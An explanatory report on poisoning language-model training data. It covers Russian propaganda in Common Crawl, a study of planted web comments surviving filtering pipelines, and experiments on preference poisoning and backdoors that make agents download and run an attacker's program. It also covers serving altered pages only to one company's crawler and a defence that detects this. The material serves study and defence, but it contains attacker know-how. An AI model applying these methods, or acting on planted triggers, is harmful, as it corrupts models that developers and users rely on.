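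Brandizzi's *The Digital Poisoners* gives a much larger count. He searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains he associated with the network and found nearly two million matches for 2024 alone. But he also found 879,992 for 2020, years before the English-language site began to build up. His list probably included ordinary newspapers, since Pravda is a common newspaper name in Slavic countries and two thirds of his matches were in Ukrainian or Slovak. He estimated that only 2.68% of the documents were hardcore propaganda.

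Brandizzi also found 21,998 matching documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a filtered dataset from NVIDIA, where they were 15 times as common as in the low-quality part. He took this as a sign that filters struggle with subtle propaganda, but it could also be because many of the matches were articles from properly edited newspapers.

Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) covers a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which leading chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. The headline attributes this to training data, but the article quotes NewsGuard's explanation that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data".

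The dates make retrieval a more likely explanation than training. NewsGuard published its test in March 2025, four months after Common Crawl held just 37 articles from the English-language site, and the models on the market that March had been trained on text collected even earlier. Training can't be ruled out, because other crawlers and training sets in other languages could have picked up more of the network's articles. But retrieval alone would explain the result, since a chatbot that searches the web for a topic few reliable sites have covered will readily find a network that publishes millions of articles.

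DFRLab tried to test for training directly. The researchers used Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives, and gave it the opening sentence of an article to see if it would produce the rest. The model's training data ended in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so they had to use older propaganda:

- **RT.** The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had captured it at least 17 times that year.
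- **Doppelgänger.** Common Crawl had nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to this Russian influence operation, but the researchers couldn't get the model to reproduce any of its articles.
- **Glassbridge.** This network of Chinese public-relations firms built its sites so that the text appeared only after a browser ran a program on the page. CCBot doesn't run such programs and had saved empty shells. The model did reproduce press releases distributed through the network, which were in plain HTML.

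DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that text in Common Crawl isn't necessarily in a model's training data. That is true, but failure to recite an article is weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on it, because models usually memorise only texts that appear many times in their training data. The RT result doesn't show that the model learned the text from Common Crawl, because news articles and press releases are copied all over the web and the model may have learned them from copies elsewhere.

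DFRLab also says the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future models, and cites the finding that about 250 documents can be enough to poison one. The experiments behind that finding trained models to react to an odd phrase that rarely occurs elsewhere. There is a vast amount of other writing about the war in Ukraine, and nobody has yet shown that 40,000 articles repeating Pravda's claims would be enough to outweigh it.

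Developers who know about the network can remove it by name. TildeOpen's developers dropped domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda sites, and also filtered their Russian-language data by topic. But a domain blocklist can miss a lot of propaganda. In *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey et al., 2026), trained coders labeled 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a Russian propaganda narrative. A domain blocklist missed most of the results that did, because mainstream sites carried the same narratives. The best language model tested did better, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms.

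### One capture, many developers

A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had used filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. Common Crawl's website still cites the study's figure, stating that 64% of language models trained on its data. More than 80% of the tokens in the training data for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, came from the archive. *Common Crawl Visibility Checker*, a web page for site owners, puts the archive's share of GPT-3's actual training at about 60%, because OpenAI gave its other sources extra weight.

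No comparable figure exists for 2026 models. Among those with public documentation, Olmo 3 took about three quarters of its final mix from Common Crawl, and JoyAI-LLM Flash also used it. The same web page for site owners associates NVIDIA's Nemotron models, IBM's Granite and Hugging Face's SmolLM with datasets built from the archive. It also says that the big laboratories stopped disclosing their training data around 2023. Some of them may still use Common Crawl heavily, but an attacker targeting one of their models can't confirm it.

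The archive is also poorly suited to targeting a single developer, because everyone who downloads it gets the same pages. Each developer then applies its own filters, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* tests how much planted text survives filtering. An attacker could exploit an obvious difference between pipelines, such as which languages they keep, but that would only separate groups of developers, not single out one.

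Many developers don't filter the archives themselves but start from a ready-made dataset such as FineWeb, which Hugging Face built from more than 96 of them. A poisoned document can therefore reach either all of FineWeb's users through the dataset or none of them, depending on whether it gets through FineWeb's filters.

Common Crawl doesn't alter its raw files after writing them, and developers often use archives going back years. A page that CCBot captured in 2024 can therefore enter a model's training data in 2027, even if its owner has since taken it down. The attacker has no control over the archived copy by then, and investigators can still read its exact contents.

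### Why it is harder to protect than Wikipedia

The timing defences proposed for Wikipedia depend on moderators finding the bad text in time. Nobody moderates an attacker's own website, so even a long delay would not help there.

Hashes don't help either, because the page was already poisoned when CCBot saved it. Carlini and colleagues conclude that any notion of which domains to trust is "ad-hoc at best".

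According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl deliberately does little curation, and leaves in hate speech, for instance, because some researchers want to study it. It offers optional quality labels, made with IBM's GneissWeb tools, that developers can use for their own filtering. The archive is not a fair sample of the web, since it favours domains with many links. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) adds that uneven blocking of crawlers may tilt training data towards low-quality or polarised material.

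Carlini and colleagues suggested trusting only content that appears on many sites, but warned that this has the same weakness as blockchains, where one person can pose as many participants. A story repeated across the Pravda network's 190 sites could pass the test, while the mechanic's notes, which are correct but appear in only one place, would fail.

They also proposed public logs of what each dataset contains, so that developers could check that they had all received the same files. Common Crawl's published index already makes part of this check possible. Two developers can use it to confirm that they downloaded the same page, but not that the page's contents are true.

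## The HalfLife study: how much planted text survives filtering

Even an honest site's page can contain text its owner didn't write. If the mechanic puts a comment box under her sewing-machine notes, whatever a stranger types there becomes part of the page that CCBot saves. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf et al., July 2026) estimates how much such text could end up in a language model.

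The HalfLife study considers an attacker who owns no website. He posts comments on other people's pages, as spammers and political bot networks have done for years, but his intended readers are the models that will train on those pages. His comments are harder to find and block than the Pravda network's articles. DFRLab could look up those articles by domain, and a developer can block a domain, but comments scattered over thousands of unrelated sites have no domain in common.

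Earlier experiments did not follow planted text through extraction and filtering. Carlini and colleagues studied the stage before, when bad data gets into a dataset. *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied the stage after, by training models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens that already contained poison and checking whether the effect outlasted the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

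Graf and colleagues follow it through four stages. Someone posts the text, a crawler saves the page, the text gets through extraction and filtering, and a model trained on it behaves differently. HalfLife is their name for the analysis that covers the route as far as the training data. A text has to get through every stage, so in outline the chances multiply:

P(in training data) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(survives filtering)

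P(injectable) is the chance that an outsider can post on a given page. Each later factor applies only to texts that passed the previous stage. If any factor is close to zero, the attack fails even if the others are high.

### Finding somewhere to post

To estimate P(injectable), HalfLife searched 100 of the large files that make up Common Crawl's December 2025 archive. It found 372,883 pages with comment sections, 85% of which ran on the blogging software WordPress. On 84,429 of the 372,883 pages, or 23%, the form appeared to accept comments without an account. An archive has roughly 100,000 such files, so if these were typical, the whole archive would contain about 84 million pages that appear to accept comments without an account.

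This count is probably too high, because a saved page shows a comment form but not what happens after someone submits a comment. The researchers acknowledge that hidden bot protections would make their count an overestimate. A site may also hold new comments until its owner approves them.

HalfLife tested comment posting on its own copies of WordPress rather than on real sites, where the posts could have harmed owners and readers. The copies used default settings, which allowed anonymous comments, and all three automated posting methods worked. This shows that WordPress accepts such comments and includes them in the page a crawler would save. It doesn't show how long the comments would last on a site whose owner reads them, or whether they would still be there when CCBot next visited. Blogs, unlike Wikipedia, keep no public edit history from which to measure this.

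Graf and colleagues also analyzed online advertising, since an advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites without asking their owners. They found no text advertisements in the roughly 1.06 million advertising slots in the Common Crawl files, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. A site usually sends out only an empty slot, which the reader's browser fills by running a program.

The researchers then fetched 10,000 of the pages again with a crawler that does run such programs. Most slots now filled, but three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that the crawler couldn't read as part of the page. About 6% contained readable text, but all of it was either Google's own topic suggestions or stray code, not text from an advertiser. P(captured) for advertisements is therefore practically zero, even with a crawler more capable than CCBot.

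### What the filters do to a comment

For the filtering stage, the researchers used Dolma 3, the open pipeline that produced the training data for Olmo 3.

For an extraction program, a comment section falls somewhere between a page's main text and its menus and footers. In the researchers' test, Resiliparse kept the planted comment word for word. That partly depends on a setting that determines whether Resiliparse treats comment sections as main content, according to its *HTML2Text* documentation. Trafilatura, which FineWeb and JoyAI-LLM Flash use, is designed to keep comments, lists and tables, while jusText focuses on full sentences.

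The choice of extraction program has a large effect on which pages survive filtering. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) ran all three programs on the same web pages and applied the same filters to each output. Of the pages that survived under at least one program, 61% survived under only one. So an attacker who knew everything about a developer's filters, but not which extraction program it used, would often guess wrong about whether a particular page would survive.

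Li and colleagues recommend that developers use several programs and keep every page that survives at least one of them. In their tests, this yielded up to 71% more training text with no loss of performance. With three programs, a planted comment would also have three chances to survive instead of one.

After extraction, filtering pipelines apply fixed rules, and most of the pages lost at this stage are removed because of their language. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran 1,904 unfiltered pages from Common Crawl's 2026 archives through reproductions of the pipelines behind FineWeb and C4, an older Google dataset. FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% and C4's kept 15.3%. Only 28% of the pages were in English. Among pages that passed the language check, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33% and C4's kept 47%, so a comment on an English page is much more likely to survive than the overall rates suggest.

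Quality classifiers can remove much more text. The pipeline of DCLM, another open dataset, ends with a classifier that keeps only the highest-scoring pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that DCLM's rules left 13% of the original tokens, and that the full pipeline, with deduplication and the classifier, left 2.1%. In the reproduction for *Anti-AI in the Wild*, the pipeline left 0.2% of the pages. Counting tokens instead of pages may explain some of the gap, because long pages contribute more tokens. The reproduction may also be stricter than the original, since it rejected nearly 99% of the pages that had passed FineWeb's filters.

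All these filters judge a page as a whole, so a comment on a well-written page benefits from the quality of everything above it. As an example, Graf and colleagues added a comment stating that gravity does not exist in Australia to a simulated page and ran the page through the pipeline. The page scored about 0.003 on the quality classifier, where 0.00001 would have been enough.

The HalfLife study also tested whether attackers could improve their text's chances of survival by rewriting it. GPT-4.1 wrote comments containing false facts, libels about public figures or false statements about which company had made a model. It was told which comments had survived the pipeline, then tried again over several rounds. Survival didn't rise significantly, probably because the wording of one comment barely affects the score of the page around it. If so, an attacker gains little from access to the filters'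 code, at least for this kind of text.

Deduplication is the filter that one would most expect to stop a mass campaign. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer does it:

1. Remove exact copies by comparing the documents' hashes.
2. Break the remaining documents into overlapping runs of tokens, and compute a compact signature from these runs. Documents with similar signatures become candidates, which avoids comparing every pair.
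3. Count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one candidate into the other. If the two are close enough, keep the one from the preferred source or of higher quality.

Deduplication that compares whole pages catches a thousand copies of a propaganda article but not a thousand copies of a comment, because two 1,000-token pages that share a 60-token comment are still 94% different. Olmo 3's last deduplication step, which removes repeated passages within pages, could catch a long comment pasted unchanged across many pages, but Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker can use a language model to produce as many differently worded versions as they want.

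### Following a thousand comments

Suppose an attacker has posted 1,000 comments on randomly chosen pages, and CCBot has saved all of them. The attacker would have had to visit about 4,400 pages with comment sections to find that many open forms. The table follows the comments through Olmo 3's pipeline, using its developers' published page counts, and then through an optional rewriting step that Graf and colleagues tested.

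| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Posted and saved by the crawler | 1,000 |
| Page passes the fixed rules (15.4%) | 154 |
| Page survives deduplication (assumed for all) | 154 |
| Page enters the training mix (about a third) | 50 |
| After rewriting, if the comment promotes a belief (65.3%) | 33 |
| After rewriting, if the comment teaches gibberish (1.2%) | fewer than 1 |

The first filtering step removes 846 of the 1,000 comments. The example assumes that no site owner deletes a comment and that the extraction program keeps every one.

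*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides one small check on whether such a calculation can predict what happens to real planted text. The researchers studied Nepenthes, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, and estimated that FineWeb's pipeline would keep 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl. One 2025 archive had 34 of these pages, so about one should have reached FineWeb. They searched the released dataset and found one. A single page can't confirm the rate, but it shows that unwanted text gets through the real pipeline, not only the reproduction.

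The same study compared three published sets of poisoned examples with clean versions of the same texts. The share that survived the filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and some of the poisoned texts survived more often than the clean ones. These pipelines remove planted text at roughly the same rate as other text.

### Rewriting as an accidental defence

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages before training, because cleaner prose makes better training data. To test whether poison survives rephrasing, Graf and colleagues added four kinds of poison from earlier research to pages that had passed all the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

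| Poison | What it teaches the model | Pages on which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | To answer a trigger phrase with gibberish | 1.2% of 257 |
| Instruction extraction | To repeat its instructions after a trigger | 1.0% of 310 |
| Jailbreak | To answer harmful requests after a trigger | 6.7% of 300 |
| Belief manipulation | That one company or product is better than another | 65.3% of 300 |

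The paraphrasing model removed gibberish and odd trigger phrases, which look like mistakes. In the jailbreak test, the harmful answer survived in 70% of cases, but it is much less useful to the attacker without the trigger. A plain statement that one company makes better cars than another usually survived because it is ordinary prose.

This matters for the 250-document finding, which depends on triggers. If a developer rephrases web pages, an attacker would need more than 20,000 documents with a gibberish trigger in the data before rephrasing for 250 to survive with the trigger intact.

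### What the poison did to trained models

Because opinions survived best, Graf and colleagues used them for their training experiments. They picked three pairs of rivals (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and wrote short exchanges that always favoured the first company in each pair. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch, with poison making up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. As a control, they trained a clean model of each size.

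The score is how often a model prefers the favoured company. A clean model scores near 50%, and the table shows the increase over the clean model's score in percentage points. "Base" is the model right after training on web text. "Tuned" is the same model after instruction tuning, which teaches it to answer users.

| Parameters | Base, 0.001% poison | Base, 0.1% poison | Tuned, 0.001% poison | Tuned, 0.1% poison |
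|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The base models clearly learned the preference. At the lowest dose, the effect was nearly four times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest.

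Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, and removed more of it in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 40% of the effect and the largest kept 14%. In the two largest models, a hundred times as much poison made hardly any difference after tuning, and at 709 million parameters the effect was smaller with more poison. With only three pairs of companies, one or two points could easily be noise, so these results are weak evidence that the preference survived in the larger models at all.

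Part of the drop may come from a difference in question format. The researchers questioned each base model in the same format as its poison, which makes it as easy as possible for the model to reproduce what it learned, but they questioned the tuned models in an ordinary chat format. The base figures are therefore close to a best case for the attacker.

The poison in the main experiment was written as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter out. HalfLife also tested the highest dose in plainer formats, and base models learned the preference from these almost as well. But the least conspicuous format, text with no conversation labels, had the least lasting effect. After tuning, the largest model trained on it had lost the preference completely (-0.3 points).

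### Whether comments could supply the dose

HalfLife estimates how many comments would get into a training set. The training experiments show what a given share of poison does to a model, but the researchers set those shares themselves, and no single experiment follows a posted comment through to a changed model. Graf and colleagues connect the estimate to the experiments by arguing that open comment sections could supply enough text to exceed known poisoning thresholds, though this depends heavily on the threshold.

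If 250 surviving comments were enough and one in twenty survived filtering, as in the table above, an attacker would have to post about 5,000 comments, which a modest spam operation could manage.

An attacker would struggle to reach even the lowest dose in the training experiments, 0.001% of tokens, which is about 59 million tokens in Olmo 3's final mix. At about 60 tokens per comment, roughly the length of the study's own examples, the attacker would need a million surviving comments and would have to post some 20 million. That is about a quarter of the number of open pages estimated for one archive, and someone would surely notice so many comments promoting Citroëns.

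Which of these is closer to the truth depends on whether the effect on a model depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. The 250-document result suggests that the number matters, but only for triggers. An opinion about Renault, like the Pravda network's claims about Ukraine, competes with other writing on the subject, and a larger dataset contains more of that writing. The share therefore probably matters more for opinions, though the study didn't test this.

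A later experiment suggests that a trigger would be the more dangerous choice in larger models too. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, then turned them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The poison taught the agents to download and run an attacker's program whenever they encountered a certain kind of file path.

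With 0.1% poison, the smallest agent issued the command on 13% of the test prompts, the middle one on 52% and the largest on 93%, even after clean training between the poisoning and the test. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That measure is generous, though a real agent would also get many chances. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer checking only performance would have seen nothing wrong.

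So the effect grew with model size here but shrank with it in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining rare associations. Ordinary training is also unlikely to remove a response to a trigger that almost never appears in the data, whereas training a model to answer users' questions repeatedly reinforces neutral language about carmakers. But Hu and colleagues added their poison directly to an already filtered dataset. Much of it resembled ordinary technical documents, and several hundred words or more of such text would look out of place in the comments under a recipe. Nobody has tested whether short comments could plant the same behaviour.

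### Defences, and developers who publish nothing

Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction programs should either remove comments or filter them separately from the rest of the page. Planted comments would then no longer benefit from the good writing above them. Developers would also lose some useful text, since the answers on many help forums are comments.

Developers could instead give less weight to pages that let strangers post without an account, or compare successive crawls of a page and scrutinize new comments. Site owners can require accounts, limit how fast anyone posts, or use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. Because WordPress runs many of the affected pages, a change to its default settings could close a large share of them to planted text at once.

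The researchers expect speakers of less common languages to be most at risk, because there is less text in those languages and the same number of comments makes up a larger share of it.

All the survival estimates come from Common Crawl and one open pipeline. A company with its own crawler may visit different pages, return to them more often or leave out comment sections. It may rephrase everything it collects, which would stop most triggers. Or it may follow *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found training "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text, and filter less than Olmo 3 does. The study has no data on which of these any closed developer does, so its rates may be too high or too low for a closed pipeline.

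## GPTBot and ClaudeBot: crawlers that name their developer

CCBot collects pages for anyone to use, while GPTBot collects them for OpenAI and ClaudeBot for Anthropic. GPTBot and ClaudeBot include their names in every request, so a site owner can see in the server's log which company fetched a page and when. OpenAI and Anthropic publish almost nothing about what happens to the page afterwards.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic document

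OpenAI lists four bots and Anthropic lists three.

| Job | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting training data | GPTBot | ClaudeBot |
| Building a search index | OAI-SearchBot | Claude-SearchBot |
| Fetching a page for a user's request | ChatGPT-User | Claude-User |
| Checking pages submitted as advertisements | OAI-AdsBot | none listed |

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes one list of IP addresses for all its crawlers, so a site can identify the company from the address but needs the user agent to tell what the crawler is for. The lists can stay the same for a long time; GPTBot's was ten months old when PPC Land looked at it in August 2026.

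OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their training crawlers obey robots.txt. Anthropic says that its other two bots do too, and that it respects requests for longer gaps between visits and won't try to get past CAPTCHAs. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. According to Search Engine World (2026), Anthropic has begun to honour the joint opt-out from AI training, while OpenAI still plans to.

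The crawlers' jobs overlap more than the table shows. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI can also train on pages that the search crawler fetches. OpenAI and Anthropic also train on some users' conversations, depending on those users' settings. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) points out that a page a chatbot looks up for a user could enter the training data as part of the conversation.

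### What they leave out

Neither company explains how its crawler chooses pages, and neither publishes site scores as Common Crawl does. Each does publish a summary of a model's training data, which briefly describes the main kinds of site the company crawled. The kinds listed in OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) include academic repositories, government resources and community sites. Those in Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, include technical documentation and mathematics sites. An attacker might infer only that a page of technical documentation has a better than average chance of being crawled.

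There is no published schedule either. Anthropic says ClaudeBot collected data for Opus 5 from March 2024 to July 2026, and it released the model on 23 July 2026. If those dates are exact, some pages went from the crawler into a finished model in about three weeks, while others waited more than two years. OpenAI gives "approximately March 2013" to May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and names GPTBot as the crawler. But OpenAI was founded in 2015 and announced GPTBot only in August 2023, so the oldest material must have come from another source, which OpenAI doesn't identify. An attacker can't plan around collection periods this long and would have to leave a page up indefinitely.

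OpenAI and Anthropic describe their filters only briefly. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the technical report released with the models, Anthropic mentions several cleaning methods "including deduplication and classification". OpenAI says in its summary that it filters for quality and safety. It gives few specific details, but does say that it uses a US government list of piracy sites as a signal when deciding which sites to exclude. The developers of Olmo 3, by contrast, published their filtering rules and the number of pages left after each one.

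The only feedback an outsider gets is the log entry for the fetch. OpenAI says only that the pages GPTBot crawls "may be used" for training, and neither company has a public index like Common Crawl's where an outsider could check whether it kept a page. If these pipelines resembled Olmo 3's, which is a guess, about one text in twenty would reach the training mix.

In exchange for all this uncertainty, the attacker gets a crawler that works for one known developer.

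### Showing one company a different page

A web server can vary its response depending on the request. Many servers send one layout to phones and another to desktop computers, and a server can send different content to GPTBot in the same way.

Suppose the retired mechanic sells her sewing-machine site to someone who wants to corrupt OpenAI's models. The buyer adds false claims to the version served to GPTBot, but still shows her original notes to readers, CCBot and ClaudeBot. Common Crawl then archives the original notes, and anyone who opens the page to check a rumour about the site finds nothing wrong. Researchers could count the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl because the network let CCBot collect them. In this case, the only stored copies of the poisoned version, apart from the attacker's own, would be in OpenAI's data, which outsiders can't search.

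Serving text only to GPTBot would solve the targeting problem of a shared archive and give the attacker slightly better feedback. DFRLab couldn't identify a single source for the Russian article that Llama recited, but a detail that only GPTBot had received could hardly have come from anywhere else. The attacker would still have to wait for a new model, which might never repeat the detail.

Selective serving already happens for other reasons. Liu and colleagues mention Labyrinth, a tool that the web-services company Cloudflare uses to feed fake pages to crawlers. Seiden and colleagues served each crawler its own text to trace where chatbots got their information. Their experiment concerned retrieval, however, and nobody has publicly traced selectively served text into a trained model.

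### Checking for a second version

A developer can look for selective serving by fetching the same page under two identities and comparing the results. Liu and colleagues used this method to study blocking. They visited the 10,000 most popular websites with an automated browser identified as ordinary Chrome and excluded the 1,487 that blocked it. They then revisited the rest under two of Anthropic's crawler names and compared status codes and page lengths between the two visits. Where only the length differed, they checked by hand. They found 1,433 sites that blocked the Anthropic names.

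Poison would be harder to find than a refusal. If a site changes "3" to "8" in a tension setting, the page stays the same length, so the developer has to compare the words. Many pages also change between visits for harmless reasons, such as new headlines or comments, but fetching both copies at nearly the same time would remove most of those differences.

The second fetch also has to come from an unfamiliar address. When Liu and colleagues ran their test, Anthropic didn't publish its crawlers' addresses, so sites had to recognise them mainly by name. A researcher could use the name ClaudeBot and get the page served to the real crawler. Anthropic now publishes the addresses, so a site can require both the right name and an address that only Anthropic can use, and the researcher would get the clean page. The published list helps honest site owners verify a crawler, but a careful attacker can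 also use it to serve a second version that may be visible only to the target.

A developer wouldn't need to check every page. Suppose 250 poisoned pages had got into a training set of three billion, and the developer fetched a random 1% again from an unlisted address. The chance that the sample included at least one of the 250 would be

1 − 0.99^250 ≈ 0.92,

or 92%. The check would take 30 million fetches, less than 2% of what Common Crawl collects in a month. Finding one page would be enough to prompt a closer look at the rest of that site. The estimate assumes that the site doesn't recognise the second visit, and that the developer can pick out a poisoned page from among all the harmless differences. The second assumption is the weaker one.

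Such a check would depart from the companies' promises. Anthropic, for example, says that its data collection should be transparent and that it uses its named bots to access web content, but the check would visit sites under a browser's name, even if only to look for tampering. Anthropic could announce the practice without disclosing the addresses, or pay an outside auditor to run the check.

The companies could also run a check without new visits, by comparing copies of pages they already hold. Both list Common Crawl as a source in their training summaries, so for many addresses they have one copy that their own crawler fetched and another that CCBot fetched under its own name. But the copies may be months apart, and many harmless pages have no second copy.

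### Impostors

A request with the user agent "ClaudeBot" may not come from Anthropic. Between 28 July and 23 August 2026, GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, recorded visitors using the names of six AI crawlers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the AI search company Perplexity. The requests came from 824 IP addresses, but the software behind them had the same technical fingerprint throughout, and each name appeared in almost the same number of requests.

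The visitors requested files in which careless site owners leave passwords and access keys, rather than collecting text. Their ClaudeBot user agent matched the real one character for character. Their other names included Google-Extended, which no Google crawler sends.

GreyNoise checked all 824 addresses against the companies' published lists, and none matched. Over the same weeks, thousands of sessions under ClaudeBot's name came from Anthropic's addresses. The real crawler requested robots.txt more than any other file, while the impostors never requested it under any of the six names. HUMAN Security, which sells bot protection, studied 16 AI crawler names for two weeks and also found that impostors regularly used them.

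An attacker who counted every "GPTBot" log entry as a visit from OpenAI, including those from impostors, would overestimate how many pages the company had collected. A site that served poison to every visitor using the name would also give copies to password thieves and researchers, who might publish them. The published address lists also help the attacker avoid both problems, by making it possible to check where each visit came from.

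### Whether the crawlers obey robots.txt

The crawlers' obedience decides which sites are in the pool, including sites where an attacker might leave a comment.

Liu and colleagues set up two small websites and recorded every visitor for six months, from September 2024 to March 2025. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, and the other's listed the AI crawlers by name. GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot all visited and obeyed the file. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, read the file but crawled the site anyway. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites a second experiment, by Kim and colleagues, in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl also complied.

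Tests like these can only assess crawlers that identify themselves. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues looked for evidence of violations in the models instead. They tested 2,622 sentences from nine kinds of website and concluded that closed models, whose weights are not public, had memorised 382 of them. The models produced sentences nearly identical to those in articles from some news sites that turned AI crawlers away.

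Cui and colleagues count this among their evidence that AI companies disregard robots.txt, but there are other explanations. A company may have collected an article before the site added its rule, and nobody could name GPTBot in a rule before OpenAI announced it. The company may also have collected a copy from another site or got the article through Common Crawl. The same study found 1,583 sites that blocked GPTBot completely but gave CCBot unrestricted access, including that of the academic publisher Elsevier.

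OpenAI now says that it also applies sites' GPTBot rules to public web datasets, where it can find those rules. Anthropic's summary describes no such step for ClaudeBot. If a site blocks both companies' crawlers but allows CCBot, a comment planted there may therefore still reach Anthropic through Common Crawl, while OpenAI should drop it along with the page.

Site owners also make mistakes in robots.txt. Cui and colleagues found 74 sites that had written "Disallow: *" where the standard requires "Disallow: /". Common software for reading the file treats the incorrect rule as permission to crawl everything, although it looks like a complete ban. Weather.com had made this error in its rule for GPTBot.

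### Which sites turn them away

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot completely, 9.5% blocked CCBot and 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot. These averages are close, but blocking rates differ widely between kinds of site. The study gives its fullest breakdown for GPTBot. The news ratings in the table come from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades news outlets.

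| Sites | Share blocking GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Shopping | 4.0% |
| Education | 9.0% |
| The 100,000 most visited | 13.4% |
| The thousand most visited | 25.2% |
| News outlets with low factual reporting | 3.7% |
| News outlets with mixed factual reporting | 8.4% |
| News outlets with high factual reporting | 55.4% |

Political slant made a similar difference. Among news outlets, 58.0% of those rated neutral blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. The researchers also classified about 15,000 websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links. Sites shared by both parties blocked GPTBot more than twice as often as strongly partisan ones, and the pattern for CCBot was similar.

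Few young technology companies block crawlers. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt files of 569 startups in October 2026 and found that 13 blocked CCBot and 11 blocked GPTBot. The researchers disclose that their company sells measurements of how visible businesses are in AI answers, but this probably didn't affect such simple counts.

GPTBot attracts more rules than the others partly because it is better known. Cui and colleagues examined about a hundred sites whose written terms prohibited AI training. In 2024, 43 of them blocked GPTBot completely, 20 blocked CCBot and four blocked Anthropic's crawler. A site owner who dislikes AI training in general may therefore still be supplying Anthropic with training data.

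Studies of robots.txt miss blocking by other means, including much of the blocking of Anthropic's crawlers. In Liu and colleagues' test, 1,433 popular sites refused Anthropic's crawlers, but only 35 of them named those crawlers in robots.txt. The 9.1% for ClaudeBot is therefore best read as a minimum.

Robots.txt rules change with business deals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the popular sites that Liu and colleagues followed removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had sold OpenAI a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found newspapers, including *Le Monde* and the *Wall Street Journal*, that admitted OpenAI's crawlers but turned other AI crawlers away. Text on such a site reaches OpenAI's training crawler but not Anthropic's, without the site having to serve different pages to different crawlers. Anyone can see this targeting, though, because robots.txt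 files are public.

Liu and colleagues found 79 sites with a rule that explicitly allowed GPTBot. Several were shops, and others were popular right-wing misinformation sites, which the researchers suspect may want to spread their claims to language models.

### Whether blocking leaves attackers a larger share

The blocking figures make it possible to estimate how much the share of planted text grows when careful publishers withdraw. If a share w of the text disappears and none of the planted text does, the planted share grows by a factor of

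1/(1 − w).

If w is 10.6%, the share of the top million sites that block GPTBot, the factor is 1.12. An attacker with 100 pages in every million would then have 112. If sites of every size blocked GPTBot as often as the thousand largest do, about a quarter of all text might disappear from the crawl, but even then the attacker would have only 134. These calculations treat all sites as equally large, which they aren't.

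The effect is much stronger in news. Suppose a crawler could once collect 1,000 articles from outlets with high factual reporting and 1,000 from outlets with low factual reporting. At the rates in the table, GPTBot would now get 446 of the first and 963 of the second, so the unreliable articles would outnumber the reliable ones by more than two to one.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked for such a shift in Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from outlets with high factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The share from strongly partisan websites rose from 27.7% to 31.0%.

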